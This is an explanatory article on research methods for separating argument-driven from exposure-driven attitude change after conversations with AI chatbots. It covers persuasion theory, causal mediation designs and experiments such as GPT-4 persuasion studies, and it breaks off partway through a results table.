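# Telling Argument-Driven from Exposure-Driven Attitude Change after Interaction with AI

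## What argument-driven and exposure-driven change are

People's views often shift slightly after a conversation with an AI system, and the same can happen when they write with an AI's help. Psychologists call this attitude change, where an attitude is a person's overall evaluation of an issue, a person or a thing. Some of these changes depend on the reasons the AI gives, while others would happen about as much with poor reasons or none. Comparing ratings from before and after the conversation doesn't show which kind of change occurred.

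Suppose a woman rates her support for a congestion charge in her city at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. She discusses it with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then rates it at 50. Perhaps the chatbot gave her traffic figures that she did not know and that were good evidence. Perhaps the sentence "the charge cuts traffic" came up six times and began to feel like something she had always known. The chatbot may have mentioned that most people in cities with a charge now support it, and she went along with them. Or perhaps she has talked to this chatbot every evening for months, is fond of it, and would have accepted most positions it presented.

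A ten-point shift makes the arithmetic easy, but experiments usually find smaller shifts. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical shift of 2.5 to 4 percentage points after the language model GPT-4 tried to change Americans' views on immigration and school education.

### A counterfactual definition

Attitude change is argument-driven to the extent that it would have been smaller or absent if the reasons and evidence had been weaker or missing. Everything else in the comparison must stay the same, including the chatbot, the length of the conversation, how often the claim comes up, and any remarks about what other people think. Exposure-driven change comes from contact with a claim or its source, regardless of how good the reasons are.

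Write Y(strong) for the woman's rating after the conversation she had, supposing its reasons were good. Y(weak) is the rating she would have given after an otherwise identical conversation with poor reasons, and Y(no chat) is her rating without any conversation. Then, roughly:

- argument-driven part = Y(strong) − Y(weak)
- exposure-driven part = Y(weak) − Y(no chat)

If the three ratings are 50, 43 and 40, seven of her ten points are argument-driven and three are exposure-driven. This split is rough because weak reasons can also affect her rating. They may persuade her a little, which would make some of the three points argument-driven, or they may put her off, which would make the seven too high. Nobody can have both conversations, so experimenters have to compare the averages of different groups.

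"Strong" and "weak" here describe argument quality, which is how well the reasons support the conclusion. Someone has to judge quality separately from how persuasive the reasons turn out to be, or the definition is circular.

The distinction matters for judging AI influence because people can check reasons and reject them, while repetition or fondness could lead them to accept false claims about as readily as true ones. Two chatbots that each shift opinion by ten points may therefore deserve different judgments, though whether a given route is legitimate is a separate question.

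### Routes that do not need good reasons

The mere-exposure effect is liking something more because one has encountered it before. The psychologist Robert Zajonc made it famous in the 1960s using materials that carried no argument, such as nonsense words and Chinese characters. The illusory truth effect is judging a statement truer because one has encountered it before. The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which something is read or understood. Repetition makes a sentence easier to process, and people may take that ease as a sign of truth. Knowing the correct answer does not fully protect them. People who can say that a kilt is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear may still find the claim that it is a sari more believable after encountering it a few times. Mere exposure affects liking and illusory truth affects belief, but the two will tend to occur together when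 a chatbot keeps repeating a claim about a policy, because it also repeats the policy's name.

Social proof is adopting a view because others appear to hold it. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) note in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that people feel surer of an attitude when others seem to share it. Chaiken (1980) lists the perceived opinion of an audience as one of the things besides a message's content that sway people. Others only have to appear to agree, as when five websites copy one press release and look like five separate opinions.

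Emotional attachment is a felt bond with an AI system that makes the user want to stay in contact with it. The closest concept in older research is liking for a speaker, which works through a rule of thumb such as "people agree with people they like." Liking is shallower than attachment, since a reader can like an athlete in a photograph at first sight, so results about liking may not apply to an AI companion someone has talked to for many months.

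Self-persuasion is the hardest kind of change to classify as argument-driven or exposure-driven. People come to believe what they have written themselves, such as an essay composed with an AI's suggestions. They may have thought of reasons and found them convincing, in which case reasons changed their minds but the AI did not supply them. Or they may have inferred their attitude from their own behavior ("I wrote it, so I must think it"), which requires no good reasons. Argyle and colleagues tested something similar. In one of their four treatments, GPT-4 offered no arguments and instead conducted a motivational interview, a counseling technique in which the interviewer draws out a person's own grounds for change. This was often the weakest treatment, although the researchers had expected it to work best, and it produced no significant shift on immigration. But participants answered questions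 for six turns rather than composing a case, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of writing.

### The elaboration likelihood model

The best-known account of when reasons matter is the elaboration likelihood model, from Petty and Cacioppo's book. Elaboration is how much careful thought a person gives to the information relevant to an issue. It ranges from no thought to scrutiny of every argument, and it depends on motivation (such as whether the issue affects them) and ability (such as whether they know enough and are free from distraction). Near the high end, people take the central route. They compare the arguments with what they already know, and their attitude depends on how good they judge the arguments to be. Near the low end, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues, which are features of the situation, such as an expert's name or an attractive face, that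 can shift an attitude without any processing of the arguments.

The theory predicts that as people scrutinize a message more, cues affect their attitudes less. It also predicts that change by the central route will last longer, guide behavior better and resist counterarguments better.

What counts as an argument depends on the reader. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with a mountain landscape and a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker may read the reasons for information about health, while a teenager who does not smoke may briefly like the brand more because the list is long. Similarly, a chatbot's answer with high information density, meaning many checkable factual claims, may give one user evidence and merely impress another.

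*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) tested the trade-off by giving 160 undergraduates a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for a fictitious disposable razor. Half the students expected to choose a razor as a gift afterwards and read that the new brand would soon be test-marketed in their city. The other half expected to choose toothpaste. The razor advertisement contained either strong arguments (twice as many close shaves as the nearest competitor) or weak ones ("designed with the bathroom in mind"), and showed either two well-liked sports stars or two ordinary Californians.

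Among students who expected to choose a razor, ratings were about 3.1 points higher with strong arguments than with weak ones, on a scale from −4 to +4, and the sports stars made no reliable difference. Among students who expected toothpaste, strong arguments raised ratings by about 0.9 points and the sports stars raised them by about 1.1.

That is the predicted pattern, with some complications. Weak arguments pulled the razor-choosers' average below −1, so part of the 3.1-point gap probably comes from bad reasons putting people off. There was also no direct evidence of the extra thinking. Students listed barely one thought each about the product, perhaps because they were asked only after all twelve advertisements, and the razor-choosers recalled no more of the arguments than anyone else. The experimenters also picked their strong arguments by testing candidates on undergraduates, which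 establishes what convinces undergraduates, not how good the arguments are. Much of this literature conflates the two.

Still, the trade-off has held up fairly well. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*.

The AI experiments of Argyle and colleagues fit the theory less well. They expected a six-turn conversation to make people engage with the arguments and so to change their attitudes more than a single generic message would. It did not, although each experiment had more than 1,800 participants and could detect differences of about two points. They suggest that the theory may need revision, but allow that longer conversations might produce different results. The findings seem to be slightly weaker evidence against the theory than this suggests. Closer scrutiny should make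 strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, so the clearest test is whether conversation widens the gap between the two. The experiments could not test this because they had no group that received weak arguments.

### The single-process objection

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that persuasion is always inference from evidence to a conclusion, and that a cue is one more piece of evidence. They call this view the unimodel, and it denies that there are two routes to persuasion.

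In their example, Dr. Smith, a noted environmental specialist, says that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and should be prohibited. One listener already believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be prohibited. She accepts Smith's claim that freon does this and concludes that it should be prohibited. Another listener doesn't hold that belief about ozone but believes that expert opinions are valid. He reaches the same conclusion because Smith is an expert. The elaboration likelihood model would put the first listener on the central route and the second on the peripheral route, even though both combined a general rule with a particular fact.

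The unimodel can explain in terms of effort why sports stars swayed only the students who were not choosing a razor. A photograph takes a glance, while five product claims take some reading, and people with little motivation use whatever evidence is easy to process. But a cue can also be longer and more complicated than a one-sentence argument. When cues and arguments are equal in length, difficulty, relevance and order, Kruglanski and Thompson expect motivation and distraction to affect both in the same way. They compare the difference between cues and arguments to that between Tylenol caplets and Tylenol tablets, where the dose matters but the form does not.

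Kruglanski and Thompson admit that "veritable mountains" of published findings seem to contradict their view. They reply that many of those studies measured, for example, how distraction affects arguments but never checked whether it affects cues in the same way. Fifteen commentaries followed, including Petty's and Chaiken's, and Kruglanski and Thompson answered in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*. Psychologists still disagree about whether the routes are distinct.

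A result from the other camp gives them some support. Before the razor experiment, Petty and Cacioppo ran a similar one with shampoo, in which attractive endorsers swayed involved and uninvolved students equally. They later suspected that the endorsers' hair had served as evidence that the shampoo worked.

The counterfactual definition holds whichever side is right, because it makes no assumption about how many processes the mind has. Under both theories, we can ask whether the woman's rating would have moved as far with worse traffic figures. The unimodel does change how to regard the rest of her shift. If she moved because most residents of cities with a charge support it, she may have reasoned, sensibly, that people who live with a policy know something about it. So exposure-driven change need not be irrational. The objection is strongest for social proof and trust in a source, and weakest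 for mere exposure. People can come to prefer a polygon shown too briefly for them to notice, and it is hard to see what premise they could be reasoning from.

### How the routes mix

When a chatbot repeats an argument, its user gets more chances to understand it and more exposure to its conclusion. Petty and Cacioppo list repetition as one of the things that affect people's ability to process a message, so on their theory it can increase argument-driven change. Repetition can also persuade people who don't process the message much. Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009) found that seeing an argument twice rather than once made it more persuasive to people who gave its content little thought, whether the argument was weak or strong.

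Repetition can even stop people from scrutinizing arguments. In an experiment by Garcia-Marques and Mackie, in *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, people new to a message responded differently to strong and weak arguments, but people already familiar with it from earlier repetition did not. Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) found that repetition increased careful processing when the topic was personally relevant and decreased it when the topic was not. An experimenter who varies only the number of repetitions could therefore unknowingly raise or lower the argument-driven part of attitude change.

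Trust can also make the two kinds of change harder to tell apart. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1983 experiment in which people read arguments more carefully when they came from a socially attractive source, so attractiveness made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. A user attached to a chatbot might likewise read its arguments more closely, and some of the effect of that attachment would then look like argument-driven change.

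This does not always hold, though. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) give a reason to expect the reverse, because readers who doubt a source's honesty cannot count on its accuracy and so have more reason to check what it says. In the two studies in *Source Expertise and Persuasion*, experts prompted closer reading when the source disagreed with the reader, and non-experts did when the source agreed.

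Arguments can also affect how people judge the source. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin, in *Current Research in Social Psychology*, found that better arguments persuaded readers partly by making the source seem more expert. This tended to happen more among readers who considered themselves inexpert.

### What each route predicts

Each route should still produce its own pattern of results when an experimenter changes one factor and holds the others constant. The predictions below are for each route acting alone. The patterns will be less distinct when the routes mix, which is why the first row makes an exception only for arguments the reader has already understood.

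| Route | What should change its effect | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| Argument-driven change | Replacing strong reasons with weak ones, or removing them; how much the issue matters to the reader; distraction | Further repetition of an argument the reader has already understood; a warmer tone; news of how many people agree |
| Mere exposure | The number of earlier encounters with the thing itself | The quality of the reasons; whether anyone makes a claim about the thing at all |
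| Illusory truth | The number of earlier encounters with the statement; how easy it is to read | The quality of the reasons that come with the statement |
| Social proof | How many people appear to agree, and whether they seem to have judged independently | The quality of the reasons; the user's bond with the AI |
| Emotional attachment | The strength of the bond; whether the user believes the message comes from that AI or from an unfamiliar source | The quality of the reasons; how many other people agree |
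| Self-persuasion | Whether the person composes the case or only reads it | The quality of the reasons the AI supplies; the user's bond with the AI |

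## Choose a design that can identify the mechanism

A simple experiment can show that a chatbot raises support for a congestion charge by ten points on average. A random half of the participants discuss the charge with the chatbot, the other half discuss something unrelated, and the researcher compares the two groups' ratings. Finding out how many of the ten points came from the chatbot's reasons is much harder. Psychologists usually ask participants how strong they found the arguments and put the answers into a regression, which gives a precise-looking number that can be badly wrong. Better designs exist, but each needs an assumption that randomization can't guarantee, and some of these assumptions are hard to believe when the treatment is a conversation.

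### Total, indirect and direct effects

The treatment, T, is the conversation. It equals 1 for people who discuss the charge with the chatbot and 0 for people who discuss something unrelated. The mediator, M, is the variable that may carry part of the effect. Here it is perceived argument strength, or how strong a person considers the case for the charge, on a scale from 0 to 10. The outcome, Y, is support for the charge on a scale from 0 to 100.

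Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms*, define the effects using potential outcomes, which are the values a person would show under each condition, including conditions that never happen. M(t) is the person's perceived argument strength under treatment t. Y(t, m) is their support under treatment t when perceived strength equals m. For one person:

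- total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))
- direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
- controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

The woman who would rate the charge at 50 after the conversation and at 40 without it might put the strength of the case at 7 after the conversation and at 4 without it. Y(1, M(0)) is the rating she would give the charge if she had the conversation but still put the strength of the case at 4. If Y(1, M(0)) is 43, her direct effect is 43 − 40 = 3 and her indirect effect is 50 − 43 = 7, which add up to the total effect of 10.

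The indirect effect has a second version, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), which is the effect of changing perceived strength without the conversation. The two versions differ if the conversation changes how much weight she gives to arguments. The conversation and the mediator then interact, which complicates several of the designs below.

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), because it is the attitude she would have after the conversation if she viewed the arguments as she would have without it. Randomizing the conversation therefore gives the average total effect but not the average indirect effect. The controlled direct effect is easier to estimate because an experimenter could in principle set M to the same value, say 5, for everyone.

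Perceived strength also differs from argument quality. Repetition or fondness for the chatbot may make a poor argument feel stronger. If repetition changes attitudes by raising perceived strength, that change is part of the indirect effect, but it is exposure-driven because it would have happened with worse reasons. Even a perfect estimate of the indirect effect could therefore overstate argument-driven change.

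### The usual regression analysis

Conventional mediation analysis fits three regressions to data from a single experiment:

- M = constant + aT + error
- Y = constant + cT + error
- Y = constant + c′T + bM + error

The coefficient a is the effect of the conversation on perceived strength, and c is its total effect on attitude. In the last regression, b is the difference in attitude associated with one more unit of perceived strength among people with the same treatment. Researchers multiply a by b to get the indirect effect and take c′ as the direct effect. If the conversation raises perceived strength by 3 units and each unit is associated with 2 more points of support, the indirect effect is 6 points. If the total effect is 10 points, the direct effect is the remaining 4, which includes every pathway other than perceived strength.

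Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, observe that nearly every issue of a leading journal in social or personality psychology contains a conventional mediation analysis, although statisticians have criticized the method for decades. A path model, such as the one in a study of AI conversations about conspiracy beliefs, combines several mediation regressions and has the same weakness.

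The weakness is an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. The first is that the treatment is as good as random, which the experimenter can arrange. The second is that the mediator is also as good as random among people who got the same treatment and have the same measured background. For example, two people of the same age, education and prior views might both discuss the charge with the chatbot, and one might come away more impressed by the arguments. The assumption requires that this difference have nothing to do with how much they would have supported the charge anyway.

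This is hard to believe, because people who distrust car drivers, trust technology or just agree easily may both rate the arguments higher and support the charge more. Researchers can adjust for traits they measured before the conversation, but Imai and colleagues point out that the method cannot handle confounders that arise after treatment, even if researchers measure them. This limitation is serious for AI persuasion. If the conversation makes people like the chatbot, and liking it raises both their opinion of its arguments and their support for the charge, the regression will count some of the effect of liking as an effect of arguments.

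### An unmeasured trait

EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, uses a simulation of a million people to show how large the error can be. The treatment raises the mediator by 0.2, and each unit of the mediator raises the outcome by 0.1, so the true indirect effect is 0.02. The direct effect is 0.5. Each unit of an unmeasured trait also raises both the mediator and the outcome by one unit.

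The regressions estimate an indirect effect of 0.22, eleven times the true value, and a direct effect of 0.30, though their total of 0.52 is correct. Once the regression controls for treatment, all the remaining differences in the mediator come from the trait, so b includes the trait's whole effect on the outcome and is estimated at 1.1 instead of 0.1. Even a sample of a million people does not correct this error.

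The estimated direct effect is also wrong, which is less obvious because the treatment was random. *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) explains why with an example of two calculus students. Alexa's class had weekly quizzes and Siri's did not, but both studied for 28 hours. Siri studied that much without quizzes to push her, so she probably loves math more and will probably get the better grade. Although quizzes help students, having had them predicts a lower grade among students who studied equally long.

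The same happens with chatbots. If two people both rate the case for the charge at 7 but only one discussed it with the chatbot, the other was probably more sympathetic to begin with. Comparing people with equal ratings therefore compares chatbot users with a group that started out more sympathetic, which makes the direct effect look too small and the indirect effect too large. In a simulation by Simonsohn, the regressions attributed 100% of an effect to a mediator that carried none of it.

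### When the attitude drives the mediator

People also tend to rate arguments as stronger when they like the conclusion. A chatbot might give no good reasons and raise support for the charge by ten points through repetition alone. If each ten points of support then add one point to the perceived strength of its arguments, the conversation raises perceived strength by 1. If perceived strength followed support exactly, b would be 10 and the estimated indirect effect would be 1 × 10 = 10. The researcher would wrongly attribute the entire increase in support to the arguments.

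Real ratings contain noise, so the error would be smaller than this. But asking about the arguments before asking about the charge doesn't remove the error, because support may already have risen during the conversation.

Researchers who already have data from a single experiment can run a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strongly some unmeasured factor would have to link the mediator and the outcome to reduce the indirect effect to zero. They still have to judge whether a link that strong is likely. Without any assumption about the mediator, the data reveal very little about the indirect effect. For yes-or-no mediators and outcomes, Imai and colleagues worked out the full range of indirect effects that fit the results of a single experiment, and the range always includes zero.

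*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) offers another partial check. If the measured mediators carry the whole effect and nothing confounds them, chatbot users and non-users with the same mediator values should have the same attitudes on average. A difference could come from a direct effect or from confounding, and the test cannot distinguish between them. Researchers studying exposure-driven change already expect direct effects, so they would learn little from a failed test.

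### Why averages do not multiply

Researchers can also randomize the mediator. One experiment would measure how much the conversation raises perceived strength, and another would change perceived strength directly and measure the effect on support. Neither average effect would be confounded, but their product can still be wrong if the effects vary from person to person. For example, the conversation may raise perceived strength most among people whose support depends least on it.

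Suppose half the participants are new to the issue and half are veterans of it. The conversation raises perceived argument strength by 2 units among newcomers, and each unit moves their support by only 1 point. Veterans' perception of the arguments doesn't change because they already know them, although each unit of change would move their support by 5 points.

| | Newcomers | Veterans | Average |
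|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the conversation on perceived strength | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of one unit of perceived strength on support | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Indirect effect | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 × 5 = 0 | 1 |

The true average indirect effect is 1 point, but the product of the two averages is 1 × 3 = 3. EGAP explains that, in general, the average of a × b equals the average of a times the average of b, plus their covariance, which measures how much the two vary together. Here the covariance is −2 because the people whose views of the arguments change are those who care least about arguments. Both experiments gave correct averages, so better experiments of the same kind would not help. To find the covariance, a researcher would need both effects for the same person.

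The estimated indirect effect can even have the wrong sign. If newcomers' perceived strength rose by 3 and each unit lowered their support by 1 point, both averages would still be positive, at 1.5 and 2. Their product would therefore be positive, although the true average indirect effect would be −1.5.

Differences between people can also hide a mechanism completely. In a small simulation in the lecture notes *Topics III*, the treatment raises the mediator for about half the people and lowers it for the rest. A higher mediator raises the outcome in the first group and lowers it in the second, so the treatment raises everyone's outcome, entirely through the mediator. But the regression gives the mediator a coefficient of zero, which makes the whole effect look direct.

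### Parallel designs

Imai and colleagues propose designs that avoid multiplying averages. In the parallel design, the researcher splits the participants at random between two experiments:

1. In one experiment, the researcher randomizes only the conversation and measures support. The difference between the groups is the total effect.
2. In the other, the researcher randomizes the conversation and also sets perceived strength at a random level. At each level, the difference between people with and without the conversation is a controlled direct effect.
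3. The researcher averages the controlled direct effects over the levels and subtracts the result from the total effect. The remainder is the indirect effect.

This works for the newcomers and veterans. Suppose the conversation also adds 4 points to everyone's support by other routes. The total effect is 6 points for newcomers and 4 for veterans, or 5 on average. With perceived strength fixed, the conversation adds 4 points. Subtracting this from the average total effect gives 1 point, which is correct.

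The subtraction requires two assumptions. The first is consistency: a person who rates the case at 7 must support the charge equally whether they reached that rating themselves or the experimenter induced it. The second is that the conversation and perceived strength do not interact in any individual, even if the interactions would cancel out on average. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which they do cancel out, and the design gives an indirect effect of 0 when the truth is 1, the largest value possible on their scale. Researchers can disprove the second assumption by showing that the average direct effect differs between levels of perceived strength, but finding no difference doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

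One example is a neuroscience experiment that used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to change activity in part of the prefrontal cortex while people considered fair and unfair offers. All the participants wore the same apparatus and did not know whether it was stimulating them, which made the consistency assumption more believable. But changing brain activity had less effect when the offer was fair, so the no-interaction assumption looks false.

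An experimenter cannot directly set how strong someone finds an argument, so the parallel encouragement design nudges this mediator instead. It randomly assigns people to an upward nudge, a downward nudge, or no nudge. The result applies only to compliers, the people whose mediator responds to a nudge, and is usually a range rather than a single number. Consistency now requires the nudge to affect attitudes only through the mediator. The nudge must also never move anyone's mediator in the opposite of the intended direction.

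Imai and colleagues apply this to an experiment by Brader and colleagues on news about immigration. In that experiment, 60% of people who saw a negative story with a picture of a Latino man were anxious, compared with 33% of the others. In the same group, 82% opposed immigration, compared with 64% of the others. To find out whether anxiety caused the opposition, a researcher could ask some participants to write about an event that had made them anxious. But writing about a fear can relieve it, so the task might lower some people's anxiety. Participants might also guess from the task that the study is about the downsides of immigration.

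A suitable nudge for perceived argument strength seems even harder to find. Telling people that economists admire the chatbot's arguments would raise perceived strength, but experts' approval can also change attitudes directly. Asking people to check the arguments carefully would raise it for some and lower it for others.

### Crossover designs

The crossover design, in which each person takes part twice, comes closest to observing the missing quantity, Y(1, M(0)). A participant who has the unrelated conversation first reports M(0), their perceived strength without the persuasive conversation. In the second session, they have the persuasive conversation while the experimenter holds perceived strength at M(0), and their rating is Y(1, M(0)). Participants who start with the persuasive conversation go through the two conditions in reverse order.

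This again requires consistency, though only on average, and no carryover from the first session to the second. *Selecting a Within- or Between-Subject Design for Mediation* describes a similar trade-off, in which testing each person under both conditions allows weaker assumptions about confounders but requires assuming no carryover. Researchers can partly check for carryover by not manipulating the mediator for a random subgroup in the second session, then comparing that subgroup's attitudes with those of people who had the same condition in the first session.

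Carryover is likely for persuasion. A person cannot forget the chatbot's traffic figures before the second session, and an effective conversation should leave their attitude changed. Reversing the order of the sessions helps only half the participants.

One way around this is to use different people in the two conditions. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés with typically White or African American names, and the White names got more calls back. Because the experimenters set the qualifications, the result is a controlled direct effect. Imai and colleagues suggest taking real résumés from Black applicants, sending them out unchanged, and sending the same résumés under White names to other randomly chosen employers. Qualifications then stay at their natural values, and no employer sees the same résumé twice. A chatbot study could likewise take the arguments from real conversations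 and show them to new readers in different settings. That would hold the arguments constant, though readers could still differ in how strong they found them.

The crossover encouragement design has two sessions. In the second, the researcher nudges a random subset of people back toward the mediator value they had in the first. The result applies only to people who respond to the nudge. Imai and colleagues adapt an experiment by Hainmueller and Hiscox, who asked Americans about either high-skilled or low-skilled immigrants and then asked about the other group two weeks later. The mediator would be people's expectations about access to public services, and the nudge could be a news story about state budgets. There was little carryover between sessions in the original experiment, but the treatment was only the wording of a question, which is probably much easier to forget than a conversation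 about one's own opinions.

### Adding and removing parts of the treatment

Bullock and Green suggest changing the treatment and leaving the mediator alone. In their method, implicit mediation analysis, researchers add or remove features of the treatment that should affect some mediators and not others. One example in the course *DATASCI 385* is a conditional cash transfer program, which pays poor families if they send their children to school. Attendance rises under the program. Adding a group that gets the money without the condition would show how much the money alone raises attendance.

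A chatbot study could use these groups:

- an unrelated conversation
- a conversation that repeats the claim and gives poor reasons
- a conversation that repeats the claim equally often and gives good reasons

The difference between the last two groups is the average of Y(strong) − Y(weak), the measure of argument-driven change under the counterfactual definition. Random assignment is enough to estimate it, without a mediator or any unobservable quantity. An ablation, which removes one ingredient to see whether the effect remains, is a design of this kind.

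Researchers have to make assumptions when they interpret the difference. Taking out the evidence may also make the conversation shorter and the chatbot seem less expert, and it is hard to separate a text's content from its style. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (Blackwell, Ma and Opacic, 2024) counts implicit mediation among the alternatives that still rely on strong assumptions if the aim is to learn about mechanisms. That seems right, but the assumption here is about a text, which researchers can inspect and rewrite, whereas sequential ignorability is about unknown traits of thousands of participants.

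The effect of one ingredient can also depend on another. Suppose repetition alone raises support by 2 points, good reasons alone raise it by 5, and the two together raise it by 10. Good reasons then add 5 points without repetition and 8 with it, and neither figure is the true share of arguments. A factorial design, which tests each combination of ingredients in a separate group, at least shows this dependence. The relevant figure for judging a particular chatbot is the effect of good reasons at that chatbot's usual amount of repetition.

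### The eliminated effect

When researchers can't remove the arguments, for example because they don't control the commercial chatbot they are testing, they can give everyone the arguments beforehand and measure how much the conversation still changes attitudes. This remaining effect is a controlled direct effect, with possession of the arguments as the mediator. Subtracting it from the total effect gives the eliminated effect.

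A hypothetical study randomly assigns participants to four groups. Half the participants first read a list of the arguments the chatbot uses. Then half of the readers and half of the non-readers discuss the charge with the chatbot, while everyone else has an unrelated conversation.

| Average support afterwards | Unrelated conversation | Conversation about the charge | Added by the conversation |
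|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to read first | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Arguments to read first | 47 | 51 | 4 |

The conversation adds 10 points for people who don't already have its arguments and 4 points for people who do. The eliminated effect is 10 − 4 = 6 points.

These four groups can't show that the 6 points are argument-driven and the 4 points exposure-driven, because the eliminated effect is the sum of an indirect effect and an interaction, and the design can't separate them. The same table could come from a chatbot that gives no arguments and persuades through warmth, if warmth works best on people who have never thought about the charge. Reading the list would make people think about it and reduce the effect of warmth from 10 points to 4, but the indirect effect through arguments would be zero.

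The 4 points are also open to doubt. For people who read the list, the conversation repeats claims they have just seen, so repetition may have an effect that it would not have in an ordinary conversation. The chatbot may also give new reasons in reply to a person's objections, in which case part of the 4 points would be argument-driven. Researchers can check the transcripts for new reasons. If people only skim the list, the eliminated effect will usually be too small, because they did not fully take in the arguments.

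Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, tested whether eliminated effects match indirect effects. Replicating an earlier study that compared results with and without party labels, they asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates for mayor. Respondents tend to assume that a Black candidate is a Democrat, so the effect of a candidate's race may really be an effect of party. Much of the effect of race did come from assumptions about party, while political experience had small indirect effects and large direct ones. The eliminated effect, which is the difference between the results with and without labels, did not always correspond to an indirect effect.

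Their solution is to add an experiment in which other respondents see the same kinds of candidates and guess the party, but do not choose between them. This measures how the treatment changes beliefs about the mediator without letting that question influence the choice. In a chatbot study, an additional group could have the conversation and list the arguments they now know, without rating the charge. Separating the indirect effect from the interaction would still require the standard mediation assumptions, including one much like sequential ignorability. Aklin and colleagues also recommend keeping the experiment without the mediator, because estimating the eliminated effect requires weaker assumptions and the extra data allow a partial test of the stronger ones.

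### Testing only whether the mediator moved

Many researchers avoid these difficulties by checking only whether the treatment changed the mediator, which Blackwell and colleagues call an intermediate outcome test. They reviewed 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals in 2022 and 2023, and 161 tested a mechanism quantitatively. Roughly 40% of those 161 used intermediate outcome tests, while only 16 used formal mediation analysis.

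In one of their examples, an experiment in Chile, students who took an hour-long tour of a museum about the victims of Pinochet's dictatorship became more supportive of democratic institutions and reported stronger emotions. The original researchers took this as evidence that emotion partly explained the change. The AI equivalent would be to find that people who talked with a chatbot rated its arguments highly and to infer that the arguments had persuaded them.

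Randomization alone does not justify this inference, whether or not average perceived strength changes. If perceived strength rises, the rise may not affect the attitudes of the people in whom it occurred. If the average stays flat, perceived strength may have risen for some people and fallen for others, and both changes may have affected attitudes.

Blackwell and colleagues show that the test can help rule mechanisms out if we also assume that the treatment never moves the mediator in opposite directions for different people. Suppose the conversation increases the share of people who find the case convincing by 5 percentage points and makes nobody find it less convincing. If the outcome is also a yes-or-no measure, the indirect effect must lie between −5 and +5 percentage points. A treatment with no effect on the mediator would have no indirect effect through it.

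The assumption is doubtful for perceived argument strength, because an opponent of the charge who hears a weak case for it may then think less of that case. It is more plausible for a mediator such as the number of times a person has seen a claim, which a conversation can only increase. Researchers can also look for subgroups in which the mediator's average moved in the wrong direction. Finding such a subgroup would disprove the assumption, and a search that finds none gives it some support.

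### How to choose

The best design depends on what the researchers want to know and what they can change.

| Question | Design | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Would the attitude change be smaller with worse reasons? | Implicit mediation: vary the reasons and keep everything else the same | The versions differ in nothing else that matters |
| What does the conversation add for people who already have its arguments? | Controlled direct effect: give everyone the arguments first | People absorb the arguments, and the chatbot adds no new ones |
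| How much of the effect disappears once people have the arguments? | Eliminated effect: compare groups with and without the arguments | The same, plus no interaction if researchers want to call the result an indirect effect |
| How much of the change passes through perceived argument strength? | Parallel design, or parallel encouragement if researchers can only nudge the mediator | Setting or nudging the mediator has no other effect on attitudes; no individual interactions (parallel), or no nudges that backfire (encouragement) |
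| The same, when people return to their starting point between sessions | Crossover design, with or without encouragement | No carryover, and no other effect of changing the mediator |
| Can a particular mediator be ruled out? | Intermediate outcome test | The treatment never moves anyone's mediator the opposite way |
| What can data from a finished experiment suggest about the mediator? | Regression with a sensitivity analysis | The mediator is as good as random, or close to it |

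For most experiments on AI persuasion, varying the reasons seems best. It estimates argument-driven change directly, and its main assumption is about the conversations, which researchers can read. A factorial version is worth the extra groups when researchers suspect that repetition or warmth changes how well arguments work. The eliminated effect is a good second choice, especially when they can't alter the chatbot. Asking participants how strong the arguments seemed is easy and can suggest what to vary next, but researchers should not use the answers to decide how much of the change to attribute to arguments.

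Sample size limits what these designs can show. An eliminated effect is a difference between two differences, so estimating it as precisely as a simple difference between two groups takes about four times as many participants. Conversations with AI often shift attitudes by only a few points, and an experiment just large enough to detect such a shift will be too small to divide it into parts.

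## Remove or weaken the arguments

The most direct way to find out how much persuasion depends on reasons is to tell a chatbot not to give any and measure how much of the attitude change remains. In experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, much of the change disappeared in all three countries. The cause is harder to identify, because a chatbot that can't use evidence has to fill the conversation with something else.

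### Conspiracy beliefs without evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, set out to explain their earlier finding that a short conversation with an AI can substantially reduce belief in a conspiracy theory. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why they believed it. GPT-4 condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who rated it at least 50. They then had three rounds of chat with GPT-4, which had access to their reasons, and rated the same sentence again.

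The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight versions of this procedure.

| Version | What was different | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-4 tries to persuade, by any means it chooses | 333 | 10.9 |
| No Facts | GPT-4 tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
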